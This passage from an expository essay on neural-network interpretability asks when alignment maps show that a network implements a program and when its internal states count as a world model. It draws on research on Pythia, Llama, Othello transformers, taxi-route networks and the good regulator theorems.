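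They found such features in real models with maps only slightly more flexible than rotations. After the rotation, these maps apply one more linear step to two of the coordinates. In a Pythia model with a billion weights, one such map made the subject's gender control whether the verb was singular or plural.

That program is implausible, but Sutter and colleagues found a more plausible case in Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights. This model gets over 99% of two-digit additions right, and an earlier benchmark suggested that it might store whether to carry a one. If it does, copying the "no carry" value from 18 + 11 into 27 + 64 should change the answer from 91 to 81. Rotations had failed to find such a variable, but the slightly more flexible map found one that passed this swap test.

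They then moved the activations to points across the plane of the two coordinates and recorded the answers. Sums with and without a carry lay apart along one diagonal, but the answer changed along the other. In a genuine case, where a verb must agree with a singular or plural subject, the activations already lay in the region that gives the right verb.

Removing the two carry directions lowered the model's accuracy on addition only from 99.1% to 98.8%, while removing two random directions left it at about 99.1%. Since 45 of the 100 possible pairs of final digits need a carry, the model would have made far more mistakes if it depended on the carry directions. This is strong evidence that it doesn't depend on them, but not proof, because other parts of the model may have compensated for the loss. The model may also store the carry in some other form.

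Testing the model's accuracy without interventions would rule out the absurd verb program, because the model writes "is" for both men and women. This test can't rule out the carry program, because the model does add correctly.

Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues had described a special case of this problem in 2024, in which the direction that separates the inputs has no effect on the output. Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues replied that a genuine variable can lie partly along such directions, so a match that uses one isn't necessarily false. This reply is harder to apply to the carry directions, which the model hardly seems to need.

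### Charging for the map

We could instead allow any map but penalize an explanation for the complexity of its map. The penalty for the table in the proof would be large, because the table contains 4,080 answers for a task with 16 inputs. The Pythia results suggest that this penalty would measure something real, because the maps needed for a high score became simpler as the model learned.

It is hard to decide how much extra complexity a gain in accuracy justifies. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* leaves this question open and notes that earlier work on probes, which are classifiers that read a variable from a network's activations, never settled it either. One option is to measure both in bits with a two-part description, where the map and the program would be the rule and a list of the swaps they get wrong would be the remainder. We could then compare two explanations of the same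 network, although we could again find only upper bounds on the lengths.

Even a good complexity penalty would miss the carry feature in Llama, because the extra step that created it consists of four numbers, which add negligible complexity compared with the rotation.

### Trying the map on new inputs

A table has no entries for inputs outside it, so another test is whether the map still works on new inputs. The result depends on how new they are. The untrained Pythia models got perfect scores on sentences outside the map's training set, because those sentences used the same names as the training sentences. When the names were new too, no map worked for the untrained 410-million-weight model. For the trained model, a reversible network used as the map still scored 100%, and a rotation did reasonably well. With new names, the test therefore distinguished a model that tracks names from one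 that doesn't, even when the map was very flexible.

Testing on held-out examples can't catch everything. The parasite features worked on those too, because the new sentences and sums were of the same kind as the old ones.

A single score can also hide that an interpretation works for only some inputs. Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Bucketing the Good Apples*, trained a small GPT-2 model to evaluate "($A$ and $B$) or $C$", where each part is true half the time. At one place in the seventh layer, a rotation seemed to isolate the final answer, with a score of about 78%. They then grouped the inputs so that swaps within each group nearly always worked. In one group, "$A$ and $B$" was false, so the answer was $C$. In the other, "$A$ and $B$" was true, so the answer was always true. Swaps between the groups often failed.

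The 78% didn't mean that the model had roughly computed the answer at that point. It fits a feature that stores only $C$. Swapping such a feature gives the wrong result only if $C$ is false in the source and exactly one of the two inputs makes "$A$ and $B$" true. For random inputs, that happens with probability

$$\tfrac{1}{2} \times 2 \times \tfrac{1}{4} \times \tfrac{3}{4} \approx 0.19$$

so the expected score is about 81%. Li and colleagues repeated the procedure on the variable they had missed, "$A$ and $B$", and in the end recovered the whole formula.

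The best evidence that a well-chosen map captures something about the network is that it can predict what the network will do in unfamiliar cases, which there would be no reason to expect of an arbitrary table. Geiger and colleagues report that in 2025 Jing Huang and colleagues used only linear maps to locate a program's variables in language models, then used those variables to predict whether the models would answer correctly on changed versions of the task. For example, a model that can say whether a price lies between two numbers may or may not answer correctly when the prices are in Turkish lira. The models tended to succeed when the variable had the right value for the new input. These predictions worked in cases where other methods could fail.

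### Accepting that implementation is cheap

Geiger, Harding and Icard draw a different conclusion from the theorem. They are inclined to accept that a network implements a program if any alignment map works, and to ask separately which implementations explain the network's behaviour. Their reason is that we could in principle use even a contrived map to control the network, changing one variable without disturbing the others and making the output follow the program.

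This control lets us make the network output what the program would, but we learn nothing from it about how the network gets its own answers. To build the map in the proof, we have to know the program's answer for every swap, and with that knowledge we could simply overwrite the activations with ones that give the answer we want.

Their second question is more useful. They point out that we rarely want to explain one fixed list of inputs and outputs, because we see only a sample of what a system does, we want to know how it will behave after further training, and most tasks have no sharp boundaries. Suppose we use the pair-matching program to explain how a child matches pairs of shapes and faces. This explanation predicts that the child will also manage with arrows pointing up and down, as long as the child can tell the two directions apart. If the child fails, we were wrong to say that they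 had learned to compare pairs in general. A program that fits only through a contrived map makes no such predictions, because nothing connects the new input to the right value of the variable.

On this view, "the network implements this program" is nearly always true but rarely informative, and the informative claims are about prediction. Most researchers use "implements" for these stronger claims, so the two camps can agree on all the experimental results and disagree only about what the word means.

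### The version that survives

Putnam's and Searle's version of the claim fails because the labels on the stone are right only for the input that actually occurred. But a narrower version is true. For practically any network that solves a task and any program for that task, some alignment map makes the network match the program, so we learn nothing about the network by showing that such a map exists.

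There may still be a fact about which program a network runs. Researchers used rotations to detect an internal difference between the two networks built to compute with $P$, $Q$ and $R$, and new names to detect a difference between the trained and untrained Pythia models. Both tests were informative because they could have given the opposite result.

Several programs may still pass these tests, which is the problem that *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* raised. Sutter and colleagues point out that this is separate from the problem of parasite features, since a match can be unique and still be false. A high swap score is therefore only initial evidence for a program, even with a linear map. The case becomes much stronger if rival programs and deliberately absurd ones score badly under the same kind of map, if removing the variable damages the network's performance, and if the program predicts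 behaviour on new kinds of input.

The objection also leaves part of Ruffini's view intact. He calls a network a model of its data because of what the network outputs when we run it, and those outputs don't depend on the choice of alignment map. The map matters only when we say how the network produces them.

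## When does an internal state model the world behind the data?

Tic-tac-toe has 549,946 legal sequences of moves, counting the empty one, but only 5,478 different positions. A program that stores the resulting board for each sequence can return the right board every time. By Ruffini's definition, this program is a model of the game's records, though a wasteful one. But no single part of it corresponds to a position, because two sequences that lead to the same board have separate entries. An error in one entry would leave the other correct.

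Li, Viégas and Wattenberg propose experimentally testable criteria for deciding when a network has a world model, that is, a model of what produced its data.

### From the world to a simple function

They divide the situation into a chain:

$$W \xrightarrow{\;\alpha\;} X \xrightarrow{\;f_1\;} Z \xrightarrow{\;f_2\;} Y$$

$W$ is the world, and the *observation function* $\alpha$ turns its state into the data $X$ that the network receives. The first part of the network, $f_1$, computes an internal state $Z$ from the data, and the rest, $f_2$, computes the output $Y$. The internal state contains a world model $M$ if a simple function $g$ recovers from it some simplified description $\varphi$ of the world:

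$$g\big(f_1(\alpha(w))\big) = \varphi(w)$$

In practice this only has to hold approximately. Researchers usually look for $g$ by training a *probe* to predict some fact about the world from the network's activations.

Both $g$ and $\varphi$ have to be simple, since an unrestricted $g$ could do the modelling itself. A practical standard for $\varphi$ is that a person can understand the description or quickly judge what it should be.

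Even linear functions can be too powerful if the internal state is very large. Suppose the tic-tac-toe program had a separate unit for each of its 549,946 sequences. A linear function could then recover the board from the internal state, because its weights could store the board for every sequence. This is one reason to add three further conditions.

A world model is *learned* if no equally simple function recovers it directly from the data. It is *emergent* if no equally simple function recovers it from the output, which excludes the tic-tac-toe program because its output is the board. It is *causal* if it helps determine the output. A model may be causal for just one aspect of the output, and it may be *local*, working only for some kinds of input. Li and colleagues suspect that local models are the most we can hope to find in general-purpose systems.

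These criteria concern the current state of the world and don't require the network to predict the effects of actions. Many researchers use the term "world model" more strictly. The survey *World Models* (Zidan, Pan and colleagues, 2026) defines a world model as an internal predictive model of how an environment evolves and how this depends on an agent's actions.

### When the model is already in the data

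The first of the three conditions is easy to overlook. Word vectors became famous for analogies such as "king − man + woman = queen", which seem to show that a network has learned about gender and royalty. But counts of which words occur near each other can already have this structure. Suppose a small collection of texts gives these counts:

| Word | Near "he" | Near "she" | Near "throne" |
|---|---|---|---|
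| man | 9 | 1 | 0 |
| woman | 1 | 9 | 0 |
| king | 9 | 1 | 8 |
| queen | 1 | 9 | 8 |

Subtracting the row for "man" from the row for "king" and adding the row for "woman" gives (1, 9, 8), the row for "queen", without any training. In real text the pattern is rougher, but Li and colleagues point out that simple linear projections of such counts come remarkably close to GloVe, a well-known set of word vectors. They therefore think more work is needed to show that language models had *learned* the linear maps of places and dates that Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark found in them in 2023.

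Sequences of measurements raise the same problem. If a network receives a planet's position at regular intervals, subtracting one position from the next gives its approximate velocity. Finding the velocity inside the network with a probe is therefore not evidence that the network learned it, because the velocity is a linear function of the input.

One way to check whether a probe's success depends on training is to run the same probe on a network with random weights. If it works about as well there, training contributed little. The belief-state experiments with recurrent networks passed a test of this kind, since untrained networks fitted the beliefs poorly.

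### The sentiment unit

Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017), in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, trained a variant of the LSTM to predict the next character in 82 million Amazon product reviews. Training took about a month. Nothing in it labelled a review as favourable or unfavourable, but one of the network's 4,096 units turned out to track this. Li and colleagues use it to illustrate their criteria:

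| Part of the definition | In the review network |
|---|---|
| World | The reviewers and their feelings |
| Observation function | Writing and collecting reviews |
| Data | The text so far |
| Internal state | The activations of the units |
| Model | The reviewer's sentiment |
| Simple function | The value of one unit |
| Output | The next character |

On a standard set of film reviews, a threshold on this one unit separated positive from negative reviews with 92.30% accuracy, compared with 92.88% for a classifier that used all 4,096 units. The network produced favourable reviews when Radford and colleagues fixed the unit at 1 and unfavourable ones when they fixed it at −1, though some of the unfavourable reviews still contained positive sentences.

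The unit seems to meet the condition of emergence, since the next character doesn't reveal a reviewer's opinion. It also causally affects the tone of the output text. Whether the sentiment model was learned depends on what we count as the data. A linear classifier could hardly find sentiment in raw characters, but a linear method that used counts of words and short phrases scored 91.87% on the same film reviews, only slightly below the unit. On short reviews, where there are fewer words to count, the network's units outperformed that method much more clearly (86.9% against 79.4% on one dataset).

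In *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, Donnelly and Roegiest (2019) questioned how much the sentiment unit matters. When they removed it and trained a new classifier on the remaining units, accuracy on the film reviews fell only from 92.28% to 91.77%, and accuracy on a set of short reviews rose slightly. They also trained classifiers on 1,000 random groups of 100 units, and most did better on the short reviews than the sentiment unit alone. The network's final state was also easy to distort. When they added "Wonderful" to the end of every short review, a classifier using all the units was right only 52% of the time.

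This refutes the suggestion that nearly everything the network retains about sentiment is in one unit. It is weaker evidence about whether the network uses the unit, because Donnelly and Roegiest tested classifiers trained on the activations, not how the network's own predictions changed without the unit. The experiment that fixed the unit's value addresses that question more directly. Later language models contain something similar. According to *Language Models Linearly Represent Sentiment*, a single direction in their activations captures most of the sentiment in a text, and intervening on that direction changes the output.

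### Information, use and error

Philosophers ask the related question of when an internal state *represents* something. Harding's *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (2023) gives three conditions that many accounts share: the state carries information about a property, the system uses that information for its task, and the state can be wrong.

Carrying information about something is not enough for an internal state to model it. *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) notes that tree rings carry information about a tree's age, but the tree doesn't use it. The amount of information a state carries also doesn't show whether the state is wrong. *Use and usability* (2026) gives the example of someone who puts on prism glasses and reaches to the left for an object on the right. The person's internal state still varies with the object's position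 as reliably as before, so it carries just as much information, yet it leads the hand to the wrong place.

The condition that a state can be wrong helps us explain a network's failures. Harding imagines a network that classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical. A possible explanation is that the network represented "waltzes" as a verb, which requires an internal state that can misrepresent a noun as a verb.

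But every error can also be described as a different program working correctly. The LSTM counter described earlier adds 0.99 for each a and subtracts 0.98 for each b, so after 100 of each it holds 1 instead of 0. We could say that it misrepresents the difference between the two counts, or that it correctly stores 0.99 times the number of a's minus 0.98 times the number of b's. A program with this formula predicts all of the network's outputs, including the mistakes.

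Geiger, Harding and Icard raise this problem for their own account of implementation, which strictly favours the program that reproduces the errors. They suggest that the program without the errors may still be preferable because it is simpler or more useful for prediction, or because a larger system treats the deviations as errors and corrects them. Both formulas for the counter are short, so simplicity doesn't help much in choosing between them. The training task helps more, since it rewarded the network for recognising strings with equal numbers of a's and b's. Harding likewise defines an error relative to a task and a measure of how good each output is.

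The standard of correctness then comes from the task, so we can't find it by examining the network alone. Some would drop the condition. *Representation in large language models* (2025) leaves misrepresentation off its list of criteria, citing doubts that representation and misrepresentation can explain success and failure by themselves.

### Boards inside Othello networks

Board games are a good test because the state of the world is known exactly. In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an 8-by-8 board, and each move flips the opponent's discs that it traps between two of the player's own. A single move can change many squares, so the list of moves doesn't directly show which player holds each square.

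Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer transformer on move lists from 20 million random legal games of Othello. The network received each move as one of 60 arbitrary symbols, with no information about the board or the rules. After training, the move it ranked highest was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. To rule out memorisation, they trained another network without any games that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves. When tested on games with all four openings, its highest-ranked move was illegal 0.02% of the time.

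They then trained probes to tell whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong on more than 20% of squares, not much better than on an untrained network. Probes with one hidden layer were wrong on only 1.7% of squares at the trained network's best layer, compared with about 26% for the untrained network.

The linear probes had failed because they were trained to predict whether each disc was black or white. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) trained linear probes to predict whether each disc belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent. These probes reached up to 99.6% accuracy, compared with 75% for black and white. A disc's colour depends on both whether it belongs to the player about to move and whose turn it is, and no single linear function can combine the two in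 the way required. The network did have a simple representation of the board, but from the point of view of the player about to move.

Not all of this representation was learned in the sense above. Whether a square is empty is a linear function of the input, because it depends only on whether the move for that square appears in the list. Disc ownership is the interesting part because it is not a linear function of the input.

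To test whether the network uses the board, Li, Hopkins and colleagues altered its activations until the probe's output changed for one square, then compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. The predictions averaged 0.12 errors per position, counting both missing and illegal moves, compared with 2.68 when the activations were left alone. The method worked just as well on boards that can't arise in a legal game (0.06 errors, compared with 2.59). Nanda and colleagues got similar results by adding the direction for "mine" or "yours" to the activations.

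These networks therefore satisfy all three conditions for representation. Their activations carry information about the board, and the networks use that information. The activations can also misrepresent the board, as they do after such a change, and the networks then produce the wrong moves.

However, the internal board doesn't explain everything the network does. Nanda and colleagues found that, from about the middle of the game, the network often had the right moves in an earlier layer than the full board. Most empty squares are legal moves towards the end of the game, so a shortcut may be enough. Changing the internal board still changed the moves in late positions, which suggests that the network uses both the board and a shortcut. A 2024 analysis described the network's computation as a bag of heuristics, much like the one found for arithmetic in language models. *Revisiting the Othello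 World Model Hypothesis* (2025) is more favourable and argues that Othello training shows language models learning the rules of a system instead of merely memorising patterns. The board experiments support part of this, but finding the position inside a network doesn't show that the network updates it by the rules.

### A street map that can't exist

A network may predict legal moves almost perfectly without encoding anything about the state. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) give an example in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*. Two players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000, until all are full. A program that picks a column at random, without tracking the game, picks a legal move in more than 99% of positions, because a move is illegal only when its column is full.

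They therefore test longer continuations. If two sequences lead to the same state, the network should allow the same continuations after both (*compression*). If they lead to different states, some continuations are valid after only one of the sequences, and the network should allow them after that sequence and reject them after the other (*distinction*). L\* uses the same criteria to decide which strings share a state.

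The tests were applied to three transformers trained on taxi journeys in Manhattan. The map had 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets, and each journey consisted of a starting point, a destination and a list of directions such as "north" and "east". One network was trained on the shortest route for each journey, another on the shortest routes after the map's distances were randomly altered, and the third on random walks. A probe tested whether the activations encoded the current intersection.

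| Training data | Next turn legal | Probe finds intersection | Compression | Distinction (precision / recall) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest routes | about 100% | 91% | 0.10 | 0.35 / 0.20 |
| Altered distances | about 100% | 92% | 0.05 | 0.37 / 0.24 |
| Random walks | about 100% | 99% | 0.50 | 0.99 / 1.00 |

A perfect map would score 1 on the last two tests. The first network found the shortest route for 97% of new journeys, but it usually treated two routes to the same corner as leading to different places.

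Some of the low scores may understate what the first two networks encode about the streets. Their training data rarely included legal turns that led away from the destination, so it was reasonable for them to assign such turns a low probability, and the test counts a turn as rejected if its probability is below 1%. The third network's compression score is harder to explain this way. A random walk can take any street, and how the taxi reached a corner doesn't affect which streets leave it.

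Vafa, Chen and colleagues also reconstructed a map from the third network's journeys. They added a nonexistent street only when they couldn't draw a journey without it. The map contained impossible streets, such as one labelled northwest that ran east, and others that would have to pass over the streets below. To check whether a few random errors could produce such a map, they added errors to correct journeys at the network's error rate. The map they reconstructed from these altered journeys was much closer to the real one.

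When Vafa, Chen and colleagues forced detours by replacing 1% of the first network's turns with the legal turn it ranked lowest, the share of its journeys that remained valid fell from 99% to 66%. Replacing 10% of turns reduced it to 6%. The random-walk network still completed 93% of its journeys with half its turns replaced.

The probe's success is compatible with these results. The activations contained information about the current intersection, but the network's choices also depended on other things, such as the route taken so far. In the terms of Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, a good probe shows that a model is present, and the compression scores show that it didn't fully determine the output. Nobody in this study changed the network's internal representation of the intersection to measure how much it contributed.

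The training data also mattered for Othello. The network trained on random games did well on both compression and distinction, while one trained on about 100,000 championship games did poorly on both. Random games include many positions that good players avoid, just as random walks include streets that efficient drivers avoid.

### Orbits without gravity

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested a different consequence of having a world model, which is that it should make related tasks easier to learn. They trained a transformer with 109 million weights to predict the positions of planets in 10 million simulated solar systems. Its predictions on new systems were almost perfect, with an $R^2$ above 0.9999.

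Newton's law gives the force between a planet and its sun:

$$F = G\,\frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2}$$

They trained the network further to output this force, then searched for a formula that fitted its outputs. The search returned a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems. One was proportional to $\cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$, and three of the five didn't include the distance $r$ at all. The search found the correct law every time for a comparison network that was given the masses, relative positions and relative velocities directly.

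Part of this failure may come from using force as the test. A planet's path hardly depends on its own mass, because the sun is so much heavier, but the force on it is proportional to that mass. The planet's mass shows up only in a slight movement of the sun, and the network received positions rounded to about 0.014 of the earth-sun distance. Jupiter moves our sun by only about 0.005 of that distance. The network may therefore have been unable to work out the masses, while the comparison network was given them. But this doesn't readily explain why the distance was missing from three formulas, and the network also did badly when it had to learn other simple functions of the masses, positions and velocities.

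Kepler could predict orbits using ellipses, without a law of force. So the result is good evidence that predicting orbits accurately doesn't require Newton's law, but weaker evidence that the network has no compact description of orbits.

Vafa, Chang and colleagues ran a similar test on five architectures: simple recurrent networks, LSTMs, transformers, Mamba and Mamba-2. The last two are newer designs that, like recurrent networks, carry a state from step to step. They trained networks on Othello and on a *lattice*, a line of five positions along which a point moves left, moves right or stays. Then they gave every state a random label of 0 or 1, trained each network further on a few labelled sequences, and checked how it labelled others. A network that has learned the states should give the same label to sequences that end in the same state, but not consistently to sequences that end in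 different ones. Each of these two properties gets a score, where 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative.

| Network | Lattice: same state | Lattice: different states | Othello: same state | Othello: different states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple recurrent | 0.57 | 0.80 | 0.63 | 0.80 |
| LSTM | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.56 | 0.61 |
| Transformer | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| Mamba | 0.57 | 0.87 | 0.68 | 0.73 |
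| Mamba-2 | 0.62 | 0.86 | 0.65 | 0.69 |

On the lattice, the LSTM did best and the transformer did worst. In Othello, the transformer did no better when it was first trained to predict moves than when it started from random weights, which gave scores of 0.71 and 0.84.

The networks tended to confuse boards that allow the same next moves. When Vafa, Chang and colleagues trained one to output the whole board, it often produced a board with some discs wrong but exactly the right legal moves. The original task was only to predict moves, so such a board is wrong by our standard but not by the task's. The third condition for representation raises the same difficulty.

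These results are compatible with the earlier Othello experiments because the two kinds of test measure different things. Probes and interventions test what a trained network contains and uses for its original task. The labelling test measures what the network learns most easily next, which also depends on the further training. A network could contain a usable representation of the board and still learn a new task using some other feature.

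### What regulators and agents must contain

Vafa, Chen and colleagues prove that if a network allows exactly the right next symbols after every sequence, it generates exactly the sequences that the automaton behind the data allows. But the tic-tac-toe table would also meet this condition, so the result concerns only behaviour. Several better-known theorems have the same limitation, though people often cite them as proof that capable systems must contain models.

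The oldest is from Roger Conant and Ross Ashby's 1970 paper *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*. A system is in state $s$, a regulator responds with action $r$, and together they produce an outcome $z$. The regulator can respond to the state itself, and its aim is to make the outcome as predictable as possible, by minimising the entropy

$$H(Z) = -\sum_z p(z)\log p(z)$$

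Conant and Ashby proved that the simplest regulator that minimizes the entropy of outcomes always takes the same action $r$ in the same state $s$, so $r = h(s)$ for some function $h$. If a state sometimes led to one outcome and sometimes to another, the regulator could lower the entropy by always choosing the outcome that is more common overall. Each state therefore leads to only one outcome, and if several actions produce it, the simplest regulator uses only one of them.

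They call $h$ a model of the system, but it may contain very little. A thermostat that heats a cold room and cools a hot one satisfies the theorem with a two-row table. If a single action produced the same outcome in every state, the best regulator would take that action and ignore the state. A regulator can also achieve low entropy with a bad result, for example by keeping a room at 40 °C. Because the regulator has access to the system's state, it doesn't need an internal state to track it. Li and colleagues find the paper inspiring, but they consider its premises very unlikely to hold in practice and the theorem of little use for neural networks.

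John Wentworth proved a version closer to the title in *Fixing the Good Regulator Theorem* (2021). His regulator sees only some evidence about the system, has to store what it needs in memory, and learns its goal afterwards. If two pieces of evidence imply different probabilities for the system's state, and the possible goals are varied enough, at least one goal requires a different action in each case, so what the regulator stores must differ too. The smallest sufficient memory therefore retains exactly the probabilities of the states, which are the beliefs that researchers have found in trained networks. The theorem does not determine what form these probabilities take in memory.

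*Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) considers an agent that is told how its environment has changed and then makes a decision. The decision affects how good the result is but not the other variables that matter to the result. The paper assumes that no single choice is best under all the changes. It concludes that, for almost all such tasks, if the agent chooses optimally under a large range of changes, its choices determine the causal relations among these variables. If the choices are only nearly optimal, they determine the relations approximately.

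For example, suppose an agent wants an umbrella exactly when it rains. We tell it that we will cause rain with probability $q$ and otherwise leave the weather alone. If the natural chance of rain is $p$, a perfect agent takes the umbrella when

$$q + (1-q)\,p > \tfrac{1}{2}$$

If the agent starts taking the umbrella at $q = 0.2$, then $p$ must be 0.375. We can also tell the agent that we will force a barometer to a low reading. If it switches at the same $q$, its choices imply that the barometer doesn't cause rain.

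*General Agents Contain World Models* (2025), by Richens, Everitt and two colleagues, considers agents that pursue many goals instead of agents that face changed conditions. It assumes that the environment has fixed rules and finitely many states, that the agent can observe those states, and that every state can be reached from every other. If the agent comes close to the best possible success rate on all goals up to a certain length, including choices between goals, we can estimate from its choices the probability that each action leads from one state to another.

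We could ask such an agent to try an action 100 times and choose in advance between the goals "it works more than *k* times" and "it works at most *k* times". If the action works with probability 0.7, a perfect agent prefers the first goal for every *k* up to 69 and the second from 70 on. Longer goals give a more accurate estimate of this probability, and the error shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the number of steps. There is no such guarantee for agents that only pursue immediate results.

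In both theorems, an outsider recovers the model by querying the agent. An agent that looked up each action in an enormous table of goals and situations would give the same answers, so the same model could be recovered from it even if it had no internal state that Li, Viégas and Wattenberg would accept as a model. The theorems also assume that the agent is competent across a range of goals or changes. The taxi network trained on shortest routes gets lost after a few detours, so the theorems imply nothing about whether it contains a map.
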